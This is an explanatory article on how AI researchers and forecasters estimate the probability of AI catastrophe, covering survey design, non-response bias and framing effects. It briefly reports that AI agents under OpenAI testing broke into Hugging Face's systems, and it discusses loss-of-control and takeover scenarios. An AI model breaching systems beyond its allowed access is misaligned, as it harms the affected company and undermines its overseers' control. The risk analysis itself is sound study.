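# How alarmed AI experts are about catastrophe, and whether better experts are more or less alarmed

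## What is being forecast and what counts as expertise

People who build or study artificial intelligence disagree about whether it could end human civilization. Many of them state their view as a p(doom), their probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparably bad outcome. Published values range from almost zero to above 99%.

The disagreement became front-page news in September 2026, when researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, a leading AI company, and accused the industry of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science (research on getting AI systems to act as their developers intend), publicly agreed with Coxon and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*. Three weeks later,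 Yann LeCun said in an interview with Forlini (2026), *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for the neural network methods behind current AI with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who are both deeply worried. Andrew Ng, who helped launch the research group Google Brain, agrees with LeCun and called the fears "much more science fiction than science" in a television interview covered in Asianet Newsable's *Google Brain Co-founder Calls AI Extinction Warnings 'More Science Fiction Than Science'*.

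All of these people know how the technology works, so picking the most qualified person and adopting their estimate will not help much. An easier question to answer is whether people with more of some relevant skill tend to give higher or lower estimates. Answering it requires knowing what the estimates refer to and which skill is being compared.

### What "doom" covers

Some people use p(doom) to mean the probability of literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or the loss of human control over society, as Scribner (2026) pointed out in *Here's how AI could kill us all*. The choice of definition can change an answer several-fold. For example, someone who thinks there is a 20% chance that AI systems permanently take control, and a 50% chance that everyone dies if they do, could report a p(doom) of 10% or 20% depending on the definition.

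Extinction, the narrowest outcome, means that no humans remain. Under disempowerment, people survive, perhaps even comfortably, but permanently lose the power to decide what happens. The most widely quoted survey of AI researchers combines the two in one question, about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Katja Grace, who leads the survey, explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methodology that the team chose the broad wording to capture any scenario that amounts to the end of humanity. As a result, nobody can tell how much of an answer refers to literal extinction. Grace suspects the share may be low, since some respondents wrote in other outcomes. Reporting the survey's 5% median as "a 5% chance of extinction" therefore overstates what respondents said.

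The Forecasting Research Institute, a group that runs forecasting studies on risks to humanity, uses a threshold that is easier to check: a catastrophe is the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. That is over 800 million people, roughly ten times the toll of the Second World War, though more than seven billion could still be alive. Sudden extinction counts as a catastrophe, so a consistent forecaster cannot give it a higher probability than catastrophe over the same period. A permanent takeover that kills no one does not count, so someone who mainly fears that outcome could give a low figure to the institute and a high one to Grace.

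Smaller disasters, such as a cyberattack that cripples a power grid or a weapon that kills thousands, rank below these. Ng accepts that AI poses real risks of this kind, including to cybersecurity, and objects only to talk of extinction. LeCun goes further and plays down some of these smaller risks too. After AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, in July 2026, he told Forlini that such incidents are "totally preventable" and come from badly designed containment. Other public figures don't specify how large a disaster they mean. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) set that figure beside Hinton's 10–20% for extinction, but the two may not be estimates of the same thing.

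### Dates and conditions

A probability without a date is hard to interpret. Hubinger's 10% covered the next decade, so until about 2036. In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, the critic Shendruk (2026) quoted it correctly but a few lines later restated it as a 10% chance by 2030. If the danger were the same every year, 10% over ten years would mean about 4% by 2030 and about 54% by 2100. Hardly anyone thinks the danger is constant, because most scenarios depend on machines that do not exist yet, but the calculation shows that people who agree about the danger can give very different figures for different dates.

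The effect also appears in real forecasts. For *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 skeptics for eight weeks of reading and argument in 2023. At the end, the median worried participant gave a 20% chance that AI would cause extinction or a collapse of civilization by 2100, and the median skeptic gave 0.12%. When the researchers asked about the next thousand years and included large falls in population and very low reported well-being, the medians were 40% and 30%. Because the tim­e horizon and the outcomes changed together, we can't tell which change narrowed the gap more. But the worried group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450, which suggests that timing accounts for a good part of the narrowing.

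Then there are conditions. Many statements about AI risk begin with an "if", most often "if high-level machine intelligence is built", which in Grace's survey means unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. To get from a conditional figure to an overall one, multiply:

P(doom) = P(such machines are built) × P(doom, if they are built)

This leaves aside any doom from weaker systems. A person who gives 50% to the first term and 20% to the second has an overall figure of 10%, and could be quoted as giving either 10% or 20%. Some warnings depend heavily on a condition. Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, wrote in a remark carried by Axios that if we build superintelligence "without more robust alignment", he expects humanity to lose control of it permanently, and that most people could then die. The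 remark is frightening, but it includes no estimate of how likely anyone is to build superintelligence that way.

In the adversarial collaboration, at least, the skeptics and the worried group disagreed mainly about what would happen after powerful AI was built. They gave similar odds of it being built by 2100, 90% for the skeptics and 88% for the worried group. To count as powerful, AI had to exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains.

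### Degrees of belief and how to score them

A p(doom) is a degree of belief, because nobody can count extinctions the way an airline can count flights and crashes to estimate the risk of a crash. Someone who gives 10% is as confident of the event as of drawing the one red ball from a bag of ten. Shendruk calls p(doom) a hunch expressed as a percentage. Scribner lists Hinton's figure but notes that he told CNN anyone who offers one is "really just making a wild guess".

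That description seems right, but some hunches can still be better than others. People also have to guess whether a government will fall by June without a table of frequencies, and some guess better than others over hundreds of such questions. Two measures show who guesses better.

The first is calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and what happens. When a well-calibrated person gives events a 20% chance, about one in five of them happens. Suppose Ann and Ben forecast rain for the same ten days, and it rains on two of them. Ann gives 20% every day. Ben gives 40% on five of the days and 0% on the other five, and both wet days are among the first five. Both forecasters are perfectly calibrated, but Ben's forecasts are more useful.

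The Brier score reflects the difference. It is the average of the squared gaps between each forecast probability and the outcome (1 if it rained, 0 if it did not), so lower is better. Ann scores 0.64 on each of her two wet days and 0.04 on each of her eight dry days, for an average of 0.16. Ben's average is 0.12. Someone who answers 50% every day scores 0.25, and someone who rules out rain every day scores 0.20.

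When an event is rare, a person who always says "no" can score well for a long time, and a short record isn't enough to distinguish good judgment from a habit of expecting nothing to happen. The problem is worse for AI catastrophe because it is a single question that may not resolve for decades. If no catastrophe happens by 2100, a forecast of 0.12% will score almost zero and a forecast of 20% will score 0.04. That one result would be weak evidence of who had reasoned better in 2023. So researchers score people on other questions that resolve soon, and hope that the skill carries over.

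The idea of the superforecaster comes from a tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, started in 2011, in which university teams competed to predict world events. The questions were about elections, wars, treaties and prices, and most resolved within a year. The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led one of the teams, the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers. After each season the project took roughly the top 2% of its volunteers by Brier score, named them superforecasters and put them to work together. Most of them stayed near the top the following year, which luck alone would not explain. Superforecasters are generalists who mostly had no special knowledge of the subjects they forecast, and the project did not select them for knowing about AI.

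### Four kinds of proficiency

"Better experts" can mean at least four things, and the evidence for each comes from different places.

Most people take AI expertise to mean skill at building AI, which is usually judged by publication. For its 2023 survey, AI Impacts contacted about 20,000 researchers who had published in six leading venues, and 2,778 responded. Publication is a good way to find working researchers but a poor measure of their skill, because the co-author of one paper counts as much as the designer of a frontier system. Employees of AI companies may be closer to the newest models, but we mostly know the views of those who choose to speak. More than 1,300 employees signed a letter in July 2026 asking for tools to slow automated AI development, but this doesn't tell us what the others think.

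Eminence, or seniority, is easier to observe than other kinds of expertise, but harder to draw conclusions from. The Turing laureates split two to one, but that is a sample of only three. According to Nolan, Samuel Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic, wrote of AI developers that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Marks is in a position to know, but gave no count, and the pattern could arise even if senior staff had no more insight than others. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) argues that the leaders of AI companies were giving the same warnings before they had companies. If worried people start a firm and hire worried friends first, its senior staff will be more worried than its recent hires, regardless of what any of them has learned on the job.

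Knowing AI safety arguments is different from having technical experience, since a person can train large models for years without reading about why they might resist control. Respondents to Grace's survey rated how much thought they had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, on a five-option scale from "very little" to "a great deal". About one in ten chose the top option. This measures self-reported attention, not whether respondents can state an argument correctly. Other studies select people by occupation, recruiting domain experts for their knowledge of the subject.

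Of the four kinds of expertise, only a forecasting record comes with a score. The main evidence comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, in which superforecasters and domain experts answered the same questions, and from a panel the institute has surveyed repeatedly since 2025. The institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* cites superforecasters' accuracy "over short time horizons" as the reason to take their forecasts seriously. It is an open question whether that accuracy extends to forecasts as far out as 2100, or to a technology without precedent.

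A person can have one kind of expertise and lack another. Hubinger has technical skill and knows the safety arguments, while a superforecaster may have neither. A result based on publication records therefore does not establish the same result for Brier scores.

### Four rival hypotheses

If safety specialists are more alarmed than other AI researchers, one possible explanation is that people who study the arguments come to worry because the arguments are good, or at least persuasive. In that case, people should grow more worried as they learn, including those who had no prior interest. The adversarial collaboration gives this little support. Its skeptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project and could summarize the other side's case well, but their median forecast moved only from 0.10% to 0.12%. Rosenberg and colleagues had recruited them as skeptics, though, so they may have been unusually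 hard to persuade.

Alternatively, the specialists' numbers could be high because people who already fear AI choose to work on making it safe. This selection effect can be very large. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of the audience at an event at Harvard University. Before the event, the median answer on extinction or disempowerment was in the 40–60% band, against 5% among the AI researchers in Grace's 2023 survey. The paper also lists differences in wording, answer format and date that could account for some of the gap. Still, people who had only chosen to attend an event gave a median about ten times that of published researchers. Alexander's point about company leaders was meant to show that their fear is sincere, but it also shows that the fear came before much of their experience.

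The third hypothesis is that forecasting skill lowers alarm. People who make predictions and see them scored may learn that dramatic changes usually arrive late or not at all. The 0.12% and 20% medians fit this hypothesis, since nine of the 11 skeptics were superforecasters and all the worried participants were domain experts. But the organizers chose the groups because they disagreed, and found the worried participants through the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common, and through staff of Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. A fairer test would compare the probabilities given by more and less accurate forecasters of the same background.

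Finally, proficiency and alarm may be unrelated, with people's forecasts coming from their prior assumptions rather than their skill. Rosenberg and colleagues found signs of this. The skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the extinction of large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. For both groups, one of the most informative things to learn about the future was whether their own peers would change their minds.

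The first three hypotheses can all be true at once. Worried people might enter the field, grow more worried there, and still be worse forecasters than the skeptics outside it. Comparing group medians would then mix all three effects. Separating them requires data on the same people over time, or on people who differ in only one kind of proficiency.

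## Large surveys of AI experts

The researchers who appear in the news are a small and outspoken part of the field, so several teams have surveyed thousands of AI researchers to learn how alarmed an ordinary one is. Most of these teams selected experts by their publications, as a sign of technical skill, but one selected its panel members for their experience with AI risk.

### The newest AI Impacts survey

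The most recent large survey is the fourth round of Katja Grace's Expert Survey on Progress in AI. AI Impacts collected the answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The main question was how likely future AI advances are to cause extinction or disempowerment. The median answer was 10% and the mean 18.3%, according to the Hungarian business site Portfolio. The question has no deadline and isn't conditional on a particular kind of AI being built, so these are overall probabilities for all time.

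Some respondents got one of two other versions of the question. Across all three versions, 1,489 people answered, of whom 51% gave at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%. The pooled mean was 18.2%, well above the median, because a minority gave very high numbers. If the people below 10% averaged 3%, and those between 10% and 25% averaged 13%, the remaining 26% must have averaged about 52%. The 3% and 13% are guesses, but any plausible values leave a group at the top who think disaster is quite likely. Opinion in the field is so spread out that "AI researchers think there is a 10% chance" is a poor summary.

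The earlier rounds asked nearly the same questions of similar people.

| Round | Researchers | Publication venues | Median probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2 | 5% |
| 2022 | 738 | 2 | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 6 | 5% |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 6 | 10% |

The 2016 figure comes from a question about "extremely bad" outcomes such as human extinction, and the later figures come from the main question on extinction or disempowerment.

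Researchers probably became somewhat more worried between 2023 and 2024, but not twice as worried, even though the median doubled from 5% to 10%. The mean rose only from 16.2% (the 2023 figure in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*) to 18.3%. Researchers seem to answer in round numbers. If hardly anyone gives 6% or 8%, the median stays at 5% until half of the respondents give 10% or more, and then it jumps. In 2023, between 38% and 51% gave at least 10%, depending on the wording of the question. In 2024, 51% did across the three versions combined, just enough to move the median to 10%.

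Their expectations about timing changed more. In 2016 they gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2061, and by the end of 2024 that date had moved to 2042. This need not have raised the answers to the extinction question, which has no deadline, because a person can expect dangerous machines 19 years sooner without thinking them any more dangerous.

An older poll had given a date close to 2042. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, published a survey from 2012–13 meant to find out how opinion was distributed, at a time when some researchers feared superintelligent AI and others dismissed it as science fiction. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence around 2040–2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. The two polls asked different people different questions, so the similar dates don't show that opinion stayed the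 same in between.

### How the survey recruits, pays and randomizes

For the 2024 round, Grace's team looked for everyone who had published during 2023 in one of six leading outlets: the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. The team wrote to 19,874 email addresses and got 2,052 replies (about 10%). It then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left the 1,580, as Portfolio reports. Researchers at the frontier companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less in these outlets. The survey is therefore most likely to miss the people closest to the newest models, and it's hard to say whether including more of them would raise or lower its numbers.

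AI Impacts pays respondents $50 for a survey that takes about 15 minutes, announces it in advance and sends repeated reminders. The payment is meant to attract busy people who have no special interest in the subject. In 2022, 8–9% of researchers responded to the first invitations, and reminders raised that to about 17%. The team also tests the survey by watching people take it and explain aloud what they think each question means.

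No respondent sees every question. Most questions go to a random 5% to 50% of respondents, so that the survey can cover more topics and compare different wordings. In 2023, 1,321 of the 2,778 respondents answered the main extinction question. The others got either a version about humans failing to control AI or one limited to the next 100 years. Nearly all respondents answered one of these versions, though some readers took the smaller count to mean that half had refused to answer. Everyone also got a separate question about extremely bad outcomes. Because the assignment is random, each subgroup should resemble the full set of respondents.

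### Whether worried researchers answer more often

Random assignment doesn't correct for differences between the people who reply and those who don't. With 1,489 answers, chance alone would move the 51% figure by only about 2.5 percentage points either way. But nine in ten of the researchers contacted in 2024 never replied, and the error could be much larger if worried researchers were more likely to take part.

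Several researchers raised this objection to the 2023 round in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined his invitation after reading the questions. He thought many of them reflected the viewpoint of people who expect doom, and objected that some required respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence will be built. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, also didn't take part, because she generally ignores emails from strangers asking for more work. She guessed that the survey attracts junior people and people "keen to have their voices heard". Other critics pointed to the project's funding from Open Philanthropy and other backers of effective altruism. Grace replied that she has written one of the best pieces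 on the arguments against AI extinction risk, and that her colleagues' beliefs vary more than outsiders think.

A small calculation shows how much this bias could matter. Let *s* be the share of respondents who gave at least 10%, and suppose that researchers with such views are *k* times as likely to reply as the others. Then

true share among everyone invited = s / (s + k(1 − s))

With *s* at 51%, the true share is 34% if worried researchers are twice as likely to reply as others, and 26% if they are three times as likely. A moderate bias could therefore bring the median back below 10%. But for only 5% of the invited researchers to be worried, those researchers would have to be about 20 times as likely to reply as everyone else.

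AI Impacts has several reasons to think the bias is small. The 2023 invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. People who open the survey can look at three pages before they have to answer anything, and only the third mentions extinction. About 15% of those who look at the questions leave without answering any, which limits how many can have left in protest. But the invitation can't have hidden the topic of risk from everyone, since some people, such as Dietterich, already knew the earlier rounds.

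About 95% of the people who answered at least one question in the 2023 survey finished it. Grace's team calculated that the median would still have been 5% if everyone who dropped out or skipped an extinction question had been among the least worried. The 2024 median is more sensitive to missing answers. Of the 1,580 researchers, 91 didn't answer any version of the extinction question. If all of them would have said less than 10%, the share at 10% or more would fall from 51% to 48%, and the pooled median would drop below 10%.

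The team also looked up demographic details for many of the people who didn't respond in 2023. Women took part at about two-thirds of the average rate and expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad, but they made up only about a tenth of the researchers contacted. People who had done their undergraduate studies in Asia also responded less often, and those who did respond gave higher risk figures, so a balanced sample might have been slightly more alarmed. Critics suspect that people who fear AI are more likely to respond than people who dismiss the subject, and this comparison can't detect that bias because it covers demographics and not views on AI.

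In the strongest check, the median was also 5% among the 2023 respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, so activists didn't produce that figure. The check is less informative about researchers who don't take part because they dislike the questions. In 2024 the team invited non-respondents to explain why they hadn't taken part, and only 12 did. Two of them mentioned harm they thought such research might do, including drawing attention away from "systemic problems" and toward long-term risks.

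The checks make the 2023 median of 5% a fairly reliable description of published researchers. The 2024 median of 10% is less reliable because it depends on a majority of one percentage point and a lower response rate (10%, against 15% the year before). An estimate of 5% to 10% seems safer than a single figure of 10%.

Even if everyone had replied, the field could still be wrong. Dietterich doubts that most respondents carry out a careful risk analysis, and they don't have to defend their numbers. Grace accepts much of this. She writes that respondents' predictions differ so widely that most individual predictions must be rather inaccurate. Averaging many guesses helps when the errors point in different directions, but AI researchers read the same papers and follow the same news, and a larger sample doesn't correct a mistake they share. Grace makes a more modest case for the survey, which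 is that it shows some people who work in AI worry about extinction. People used to say that nobody in the field did, which would be reassuring if it were true.

### Asking what worries researchers most

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) got a very different impression of the field by not asking for probabilities. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, they argue that Grace's approach treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future, and hides how uncertain and varied their views are. The University College London team surveyed researchers in June and July 2024. One open-ended question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?"

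The team collected 43,325 papers in four AI-related categories from an online repository and invited 99,516 of their authors to take the survey. These authors included social scientists who study AI and scientists who apply it in other fields, so the group is broader than the one Grace surveys. The analysis covered 4,260 people, of whom 3,718 answered the open question. The team sorted these answers by hand into about 50 categories, assigning each answer to up to three.

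Only 3.4% of the answers mentioned existential risk. The most common concern was malicious use (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that the share for existential risk was about the same in universities and in industry. Karanam sorted most of the answers.

Karanam also lists other categories related to Grace's question: alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and disempowerment (1.0%). Adding these to existential risk gives at most 12%, since one answer could fall into several categories. That is well above 3%, but still a small minority.

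Non-response is a problem for this survey too. AI Impacts puts its response rate at 4%, compared with 15% for Grace's 2023 survey, but the 4% counts only the 4,260 people in the final analysis, while the 15% counts everyone who gave any answer. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6%, which counts all 7,595 people who started the survey. O'Donovan's team offered no payment, and Grace's group says it found no sign that the team tried to measure whether non-respondents had different views.

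The two surveys can both be accurate because they asked different questions. The London team asked which worry comes first, and Grace asked how likely one particular outcome is. A researcher can give extinction or disempowerment a 10% chance and still name misinformation, which is already happening, as the biggest worry. Grace's respondents had the same priorities when they rated their concern about developments over the next thirty years. In the 2024 round, according to Portfolio, 83% thought AI making it easier to spread false information warranted substantial or extreme concern, and 46% thought the same of powerful AI with badly set goals.

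So Karanam goes too far in answering the question in her title with "Our survey suggests not", because something can worry people without being their greatest worry. Still, her result is hard to reconcile with taking the 10% at face value. A 10% chance of everyone dying means an expected 800 million deaths, far more than misinformation is likely to cause. Researchers who firmly believed in a 10% chance would probably mention the danger more often. Perhaps they think it is many decades away, or have a mild form of disempowerment in mind. Many may also have had no number until Grace asked for one, and may not be confident in the one they gave.

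### A panel of risk specialists

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts who work on AI risk. They came from 37 countries and included AI researchers, policy advisers and governance specialists. To qualify, a person needed two years in a relevant job or at least three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. This expertise is closer to knowledge of the safety arguments than to skill at building AI.

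The team used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see how the others answered and why, and can then revise their own answers. It held three monthly rounds from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three. They considered 24 risks, from discrimination to AI systems that pursue the wrong goals. For each risk, each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to 2030.

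Assuming that governments and companies carry on as they do now, the experts gave the highest mean probabilities of catastrophic harm to AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design (21.5%), and to people using AI for weapons and cyberattacks (21.0%). Power centralization followed at 18.0%. Eighteen of the 24 risks reached at least 10%. When the experts instead assumed practical, cost-effective countermeasures, the top two figures fell to 12% each. AI misalignment, the category closest to an AI takeover, fell by 8 points to 9%.

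Chances of one in five within five years are higher than Grace's median of 10% for all time, but they include much less severe events. Saeri and colleagues counted an event as a catastrophe if it caused more than one million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on a similar scale, such as the global collapse of democracy. The Forecasting Research Institute's threshold of 10% of humanity is about 800 times as many deaths. $100 billion is roughly a thousandth of what the world economy produces in a year, so one very costly cyberattack could count as a catastrophe in this study without making extinction any more likely.

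The 24 figures can't be combined into one overall probability either. The team warns against doing so, because the risks are probably correlated and it never asked about the combined chance. If the risks were independent, eighteen of them at 10% each would give an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030. Some categories also overlap. For example, an AI system that helped to make a biological weapon could count both as a dangerous capability and as weapons use.

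There are also good reasons to expect high probabilities from this panel. Some experts volunteered through a public form, and colleagues nominated others. Of the 826 people the team invited directly or through nominations, 163 completed the survey. Experts gave probabilities only for risks they considered part of their own specialty, so each risk had between 34 and 163 respondents. Someone who has spent years on AI-assisted weapons probably rates them as more dangerous than a colleague who works on privacy does. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge both problems and add that their experts have no track record as forecasters. The ranking of the risks is therefore more useful than the percentages.

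### Experts compared with the public

Despite these worries, AI experts are more hopeful about AI than the public is. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 56% of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 17% of American adults, according to Portfolio. Pew surveyed 1,013 experts. O'Donovan and colleagues note that the experts, like the public, wanted more regulation.

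Their own survey supports the same conclusion. In it, 87% of researchers thought AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks, compared with 57% in a 2023 survey of the British public. 9% of the researchers thought the risks were greater, compared with 28% of the public. The comparison is rough because the researchers came from 92 countries, but the British researchers gave much the same answers as the rest. The two groups were closer on specific harms, with disinformation, the use of data without consent and cybercrime the three most common choices in both.

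So the gap is mostly about benefits, and researchers can be hopeful about AI and still be alarmed by it. In Grace's 2023 round, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones, yet nearly half of that group gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. O'Donovan and colleagues also cite a survey by Bao and colleagues of 2,352 AI scientists, about 41% of whom saw both high risks and high benefits in AI, roughly twice the share among the public. Someone with that view could truthfully tell Pew that AI will be good for the country and tell Grace that there is a 10% chance it ends in disaster.

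All of these answers are at least a year old. In October 2026 the news outlet Cybernews polled 103 researchers who had published or contributed to work on AI, and the Romanian news site Playtech reported the results in *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. About 30% found it very plausible that AI able to improve itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33% found it somewhat plausible. Nearly half still expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run. With so few respondents, the 30% figure has a margin of error of about nine points.

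## How the wording of a question changes the answer

Grace and O'Donovan asked different people different questions, so it is hard to say how much of the gap between their results comes from the people. The AI Impacts survey is a better test of wording because it randomly assigns versions of a question, so similar groups of people answer each version. Any difference between the groups' answers that is too big to be chance is a framing effect, meaning that the way the question was put caused it.

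### Three versions of the extinction question

In 2023 the median answer was 5% to the main question, 10% when the question asked about humans failing to control AI, and 5% when it asked only about the next 100 years.

The 10% is odd because losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could end in extinction, so it can't be more likely than all the ways together. Each respondent saw only one version, so no individual contradicted themselves, but the groups were alike and the narrower question got the higher answer. Perhaps naming a specific route makes the disaster easier to imagine. The 100-year limit made no difference to the median. Respondents may expect any such disaster to come within a century, or they may have paid little attention to the deadline.

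The doubling of the median from 5% to 10% exaggerates the difference between the versions, because answers cluster at round numbers. The share of respondents who answered 10% or more ranged only from 41.2% to 51.4% across the versions, according to the 2023 paper, as quoted in IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity*. Still, when two surveys report medians of 5% and 10%, a few words in the question could account for the gap.

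### Tasks, occupations and dates

Wording has a much larger effect on answers about timing. AI Impacts asks about timing in two formats. In the fixed-probabilities format, respondents give the number of years until a milestone has a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of having happened. In the fixed-years format, they give the chance that it will happen within set periods, such as 10, 20 and 40 years.

There are also two milestones: high-level machine intelligence, which is defined by tasks, and full automation of labor, which is defined by occupations. Labor is fully automatable when, for any occupation, machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than human workers. Both definitions exclude work in which being human is an intrinsic advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and both concern feasibility, not adoption.

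Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, published the raw answers from the 2023 round. These are some of the medians:

| Milestone | Years until a 50% chance | Chance within 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence | 20 | 30% |
| Full automation of labor | 70 | 2% |

The first row shows the effect of the format. Respondents who named a date gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years. Those who gave probabilities put the chance at 30% for 20 years, and their median reached 50% only at 40 years. Asking for probabilities also led to later forecasts for single jobs, such as retail salesperson.

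The difference between the rows is much harder to justify. Occupations are made up of tasks, so once machines do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can also do every occupation better and more cheaply. Full automation of labor should therefore arrive no later than high-level machine intelligence, and if anything earlier, since full automation only requires that the machines could be built. Yet the median chance within 20 years was 30% for the tasks and 2% for the occupations.

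AI Impacts combined respondents' answers to the two formats into one forecast, which in 2023 gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and of full automation by 2116, a gap of 69 years. In 2024 the dates were 2042 and 2098, still 56 years apart. Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so large, though they think the different definitions and questions may explain part of it.

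The two sets of questions also differ in other ways. Respondents are told to assume that science continues without major disruption only in the questions about tasks. That assumption could make their forecasts earlier, but it could explain a gap of decades only if respondents thought a disruption very likely. The order of the questions seems a more likely explanation. Respondents answer questions about particular occupations before they are asked about full automation of labor. Someone who has just tried to picture a machine replacing a surgeon may give a later date for "all occupations" than for "every task", which brings no particular job to mind.

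People who read about the 2023 survey often don't learn of the puzzling 69-year gap between its dates for the two milestones. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the survey and found seven that reported a date for either milestone. Six gave only the earlier date, for tasks, and the seventh gave both. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) mentions the gap, but describes high-level machine intelligence as the ability to do most human professions about as well as a typical human. That is a much lower standard than the one in Grace's survey, and it makes the gap look reasonable.

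### Turning answers into one date

AI Impacts calculated the year 2047 from respondents' answers. Each respondent gave three points, such as a 10% chance in 5 years, 50% in 20 and 90% in 50. AI Impacts then fitted a smooth curve to each person's points, averaged everyone's probabilities for each future year, and took the year when the average reached 50%. Adamczewski tested how much these steps affect the result.

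The choice of curve mattered very little. AI Impacts used the gamma distribution, which has two adjustable numbers and so can match two points exactly but usually not three. Some of the fits were terrible, such as one that gave 99.98% where the respondent had given a 90% chance within 150 years. But when Adamczewski used curves that pass through all three points instead, the combined result hardly changed.

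The method of pooling matters more, mainly for the early and late dates. With AI Impacts' averaging, full automation of labor reached a 20% chance in 2051 and an 80% chance only in 2843. The second date is so late because a minority of respondents gave very low probabilities, which hold the average down even for years by which most respondents think automation is nearly certain. The median doesn't depend on how extreme that minority is, so it gives a narrower range of dates. Adamczewski prefers the median, with little confidence, and also merges the answers on tasks and occupations, which gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. Someone citing this survey could therefore give 2047, 2073 or 2116 as the year in which experts expect machines to be able to do all human work.

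The method of pooling answers can matter even more when probabilities are small. If one person answers 1% and another answers 10%, the ordinary average is 5.5%. If the first person then lowers their answer tenfold, to 0.1%, the average falls only to 5.05%. Another method converts each probability to odds, takes the geometric mean (for two numbers, the square root of their product), and converts the result back to a probability, which in this example falls from 3.2% to 1.0%. Adamczewski couldn't use this method on the survey because too many people had answered exactly 0% or 100%, and a single such answer can decide the whole result. When forecasters disagree a thousandfold about extinction, a group's average depends heavily on which method the researchers chose.

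Merging the two milestones gives a convenient headline figure, but it doesn't show which answer the experts believe. Adamczewski acknowledges that a purist might call the experts' opinion undefined or unstable. That seems roughly right, at least for full automation, because most respondents had probably never needed to estimate a date for it before the survey.

### Percentages and odds

The largest framing effect on record is in estimates of the risk of human extinction. As part of its work on the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public how likely humanity is to go extinct by 2100 from any cause. When people answered in percentages, the median was 5%. When people answered in the form "1 in X", after seeing examples of rare events such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, the median was roughly a million times lower. Accounts of the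 exact figure range from 1 in 15 million to 1 in 30 million.

The second version changed two things, so we can't tell how much of the drop came from asking for odds and how much came from listing rare events such as lightning strikes. Asking for a percentage could lead people to enter a whole number, and the smallest one above zero is 1%. Seeing a list of rare events could also make people think the right answer is very small.

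Most people probably had no number in mind and based their answers on the question's format, so the lower figure, 1 in 30 million, is not good evidence of the public's real opinion. It is far below even the natural risk of extinction. A typical mammal species lasts about a million years, which implies a chance of roughly 1 in 13,000 of dying out by 2100, even without nuclear weapons or AI.

AI researchers are better with numbers, but they too might write "5%" just to mean "small". Grace answers this objection in AI Impacts' FAQ. Someone whose real estimate is 0.0001%, but who feels obliged to enter a whole number, would enter 0% or 1%, and it's hard to see why they would enter 5%. Many respondents also gave 10% or 50%, and if "5%" meant less than 1%, those answers would need some strange reinterpretation too. Grace adds that she knows of only one study that found the effect, and that even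 if others replicated it, odds would not necessarily be more reliable. Researchers who had thought a lot about the subject gave figures similar to or somewhat higher than everyone else's, which she argues is evidence against the idea that thinking harder leads people to tiny numbers.

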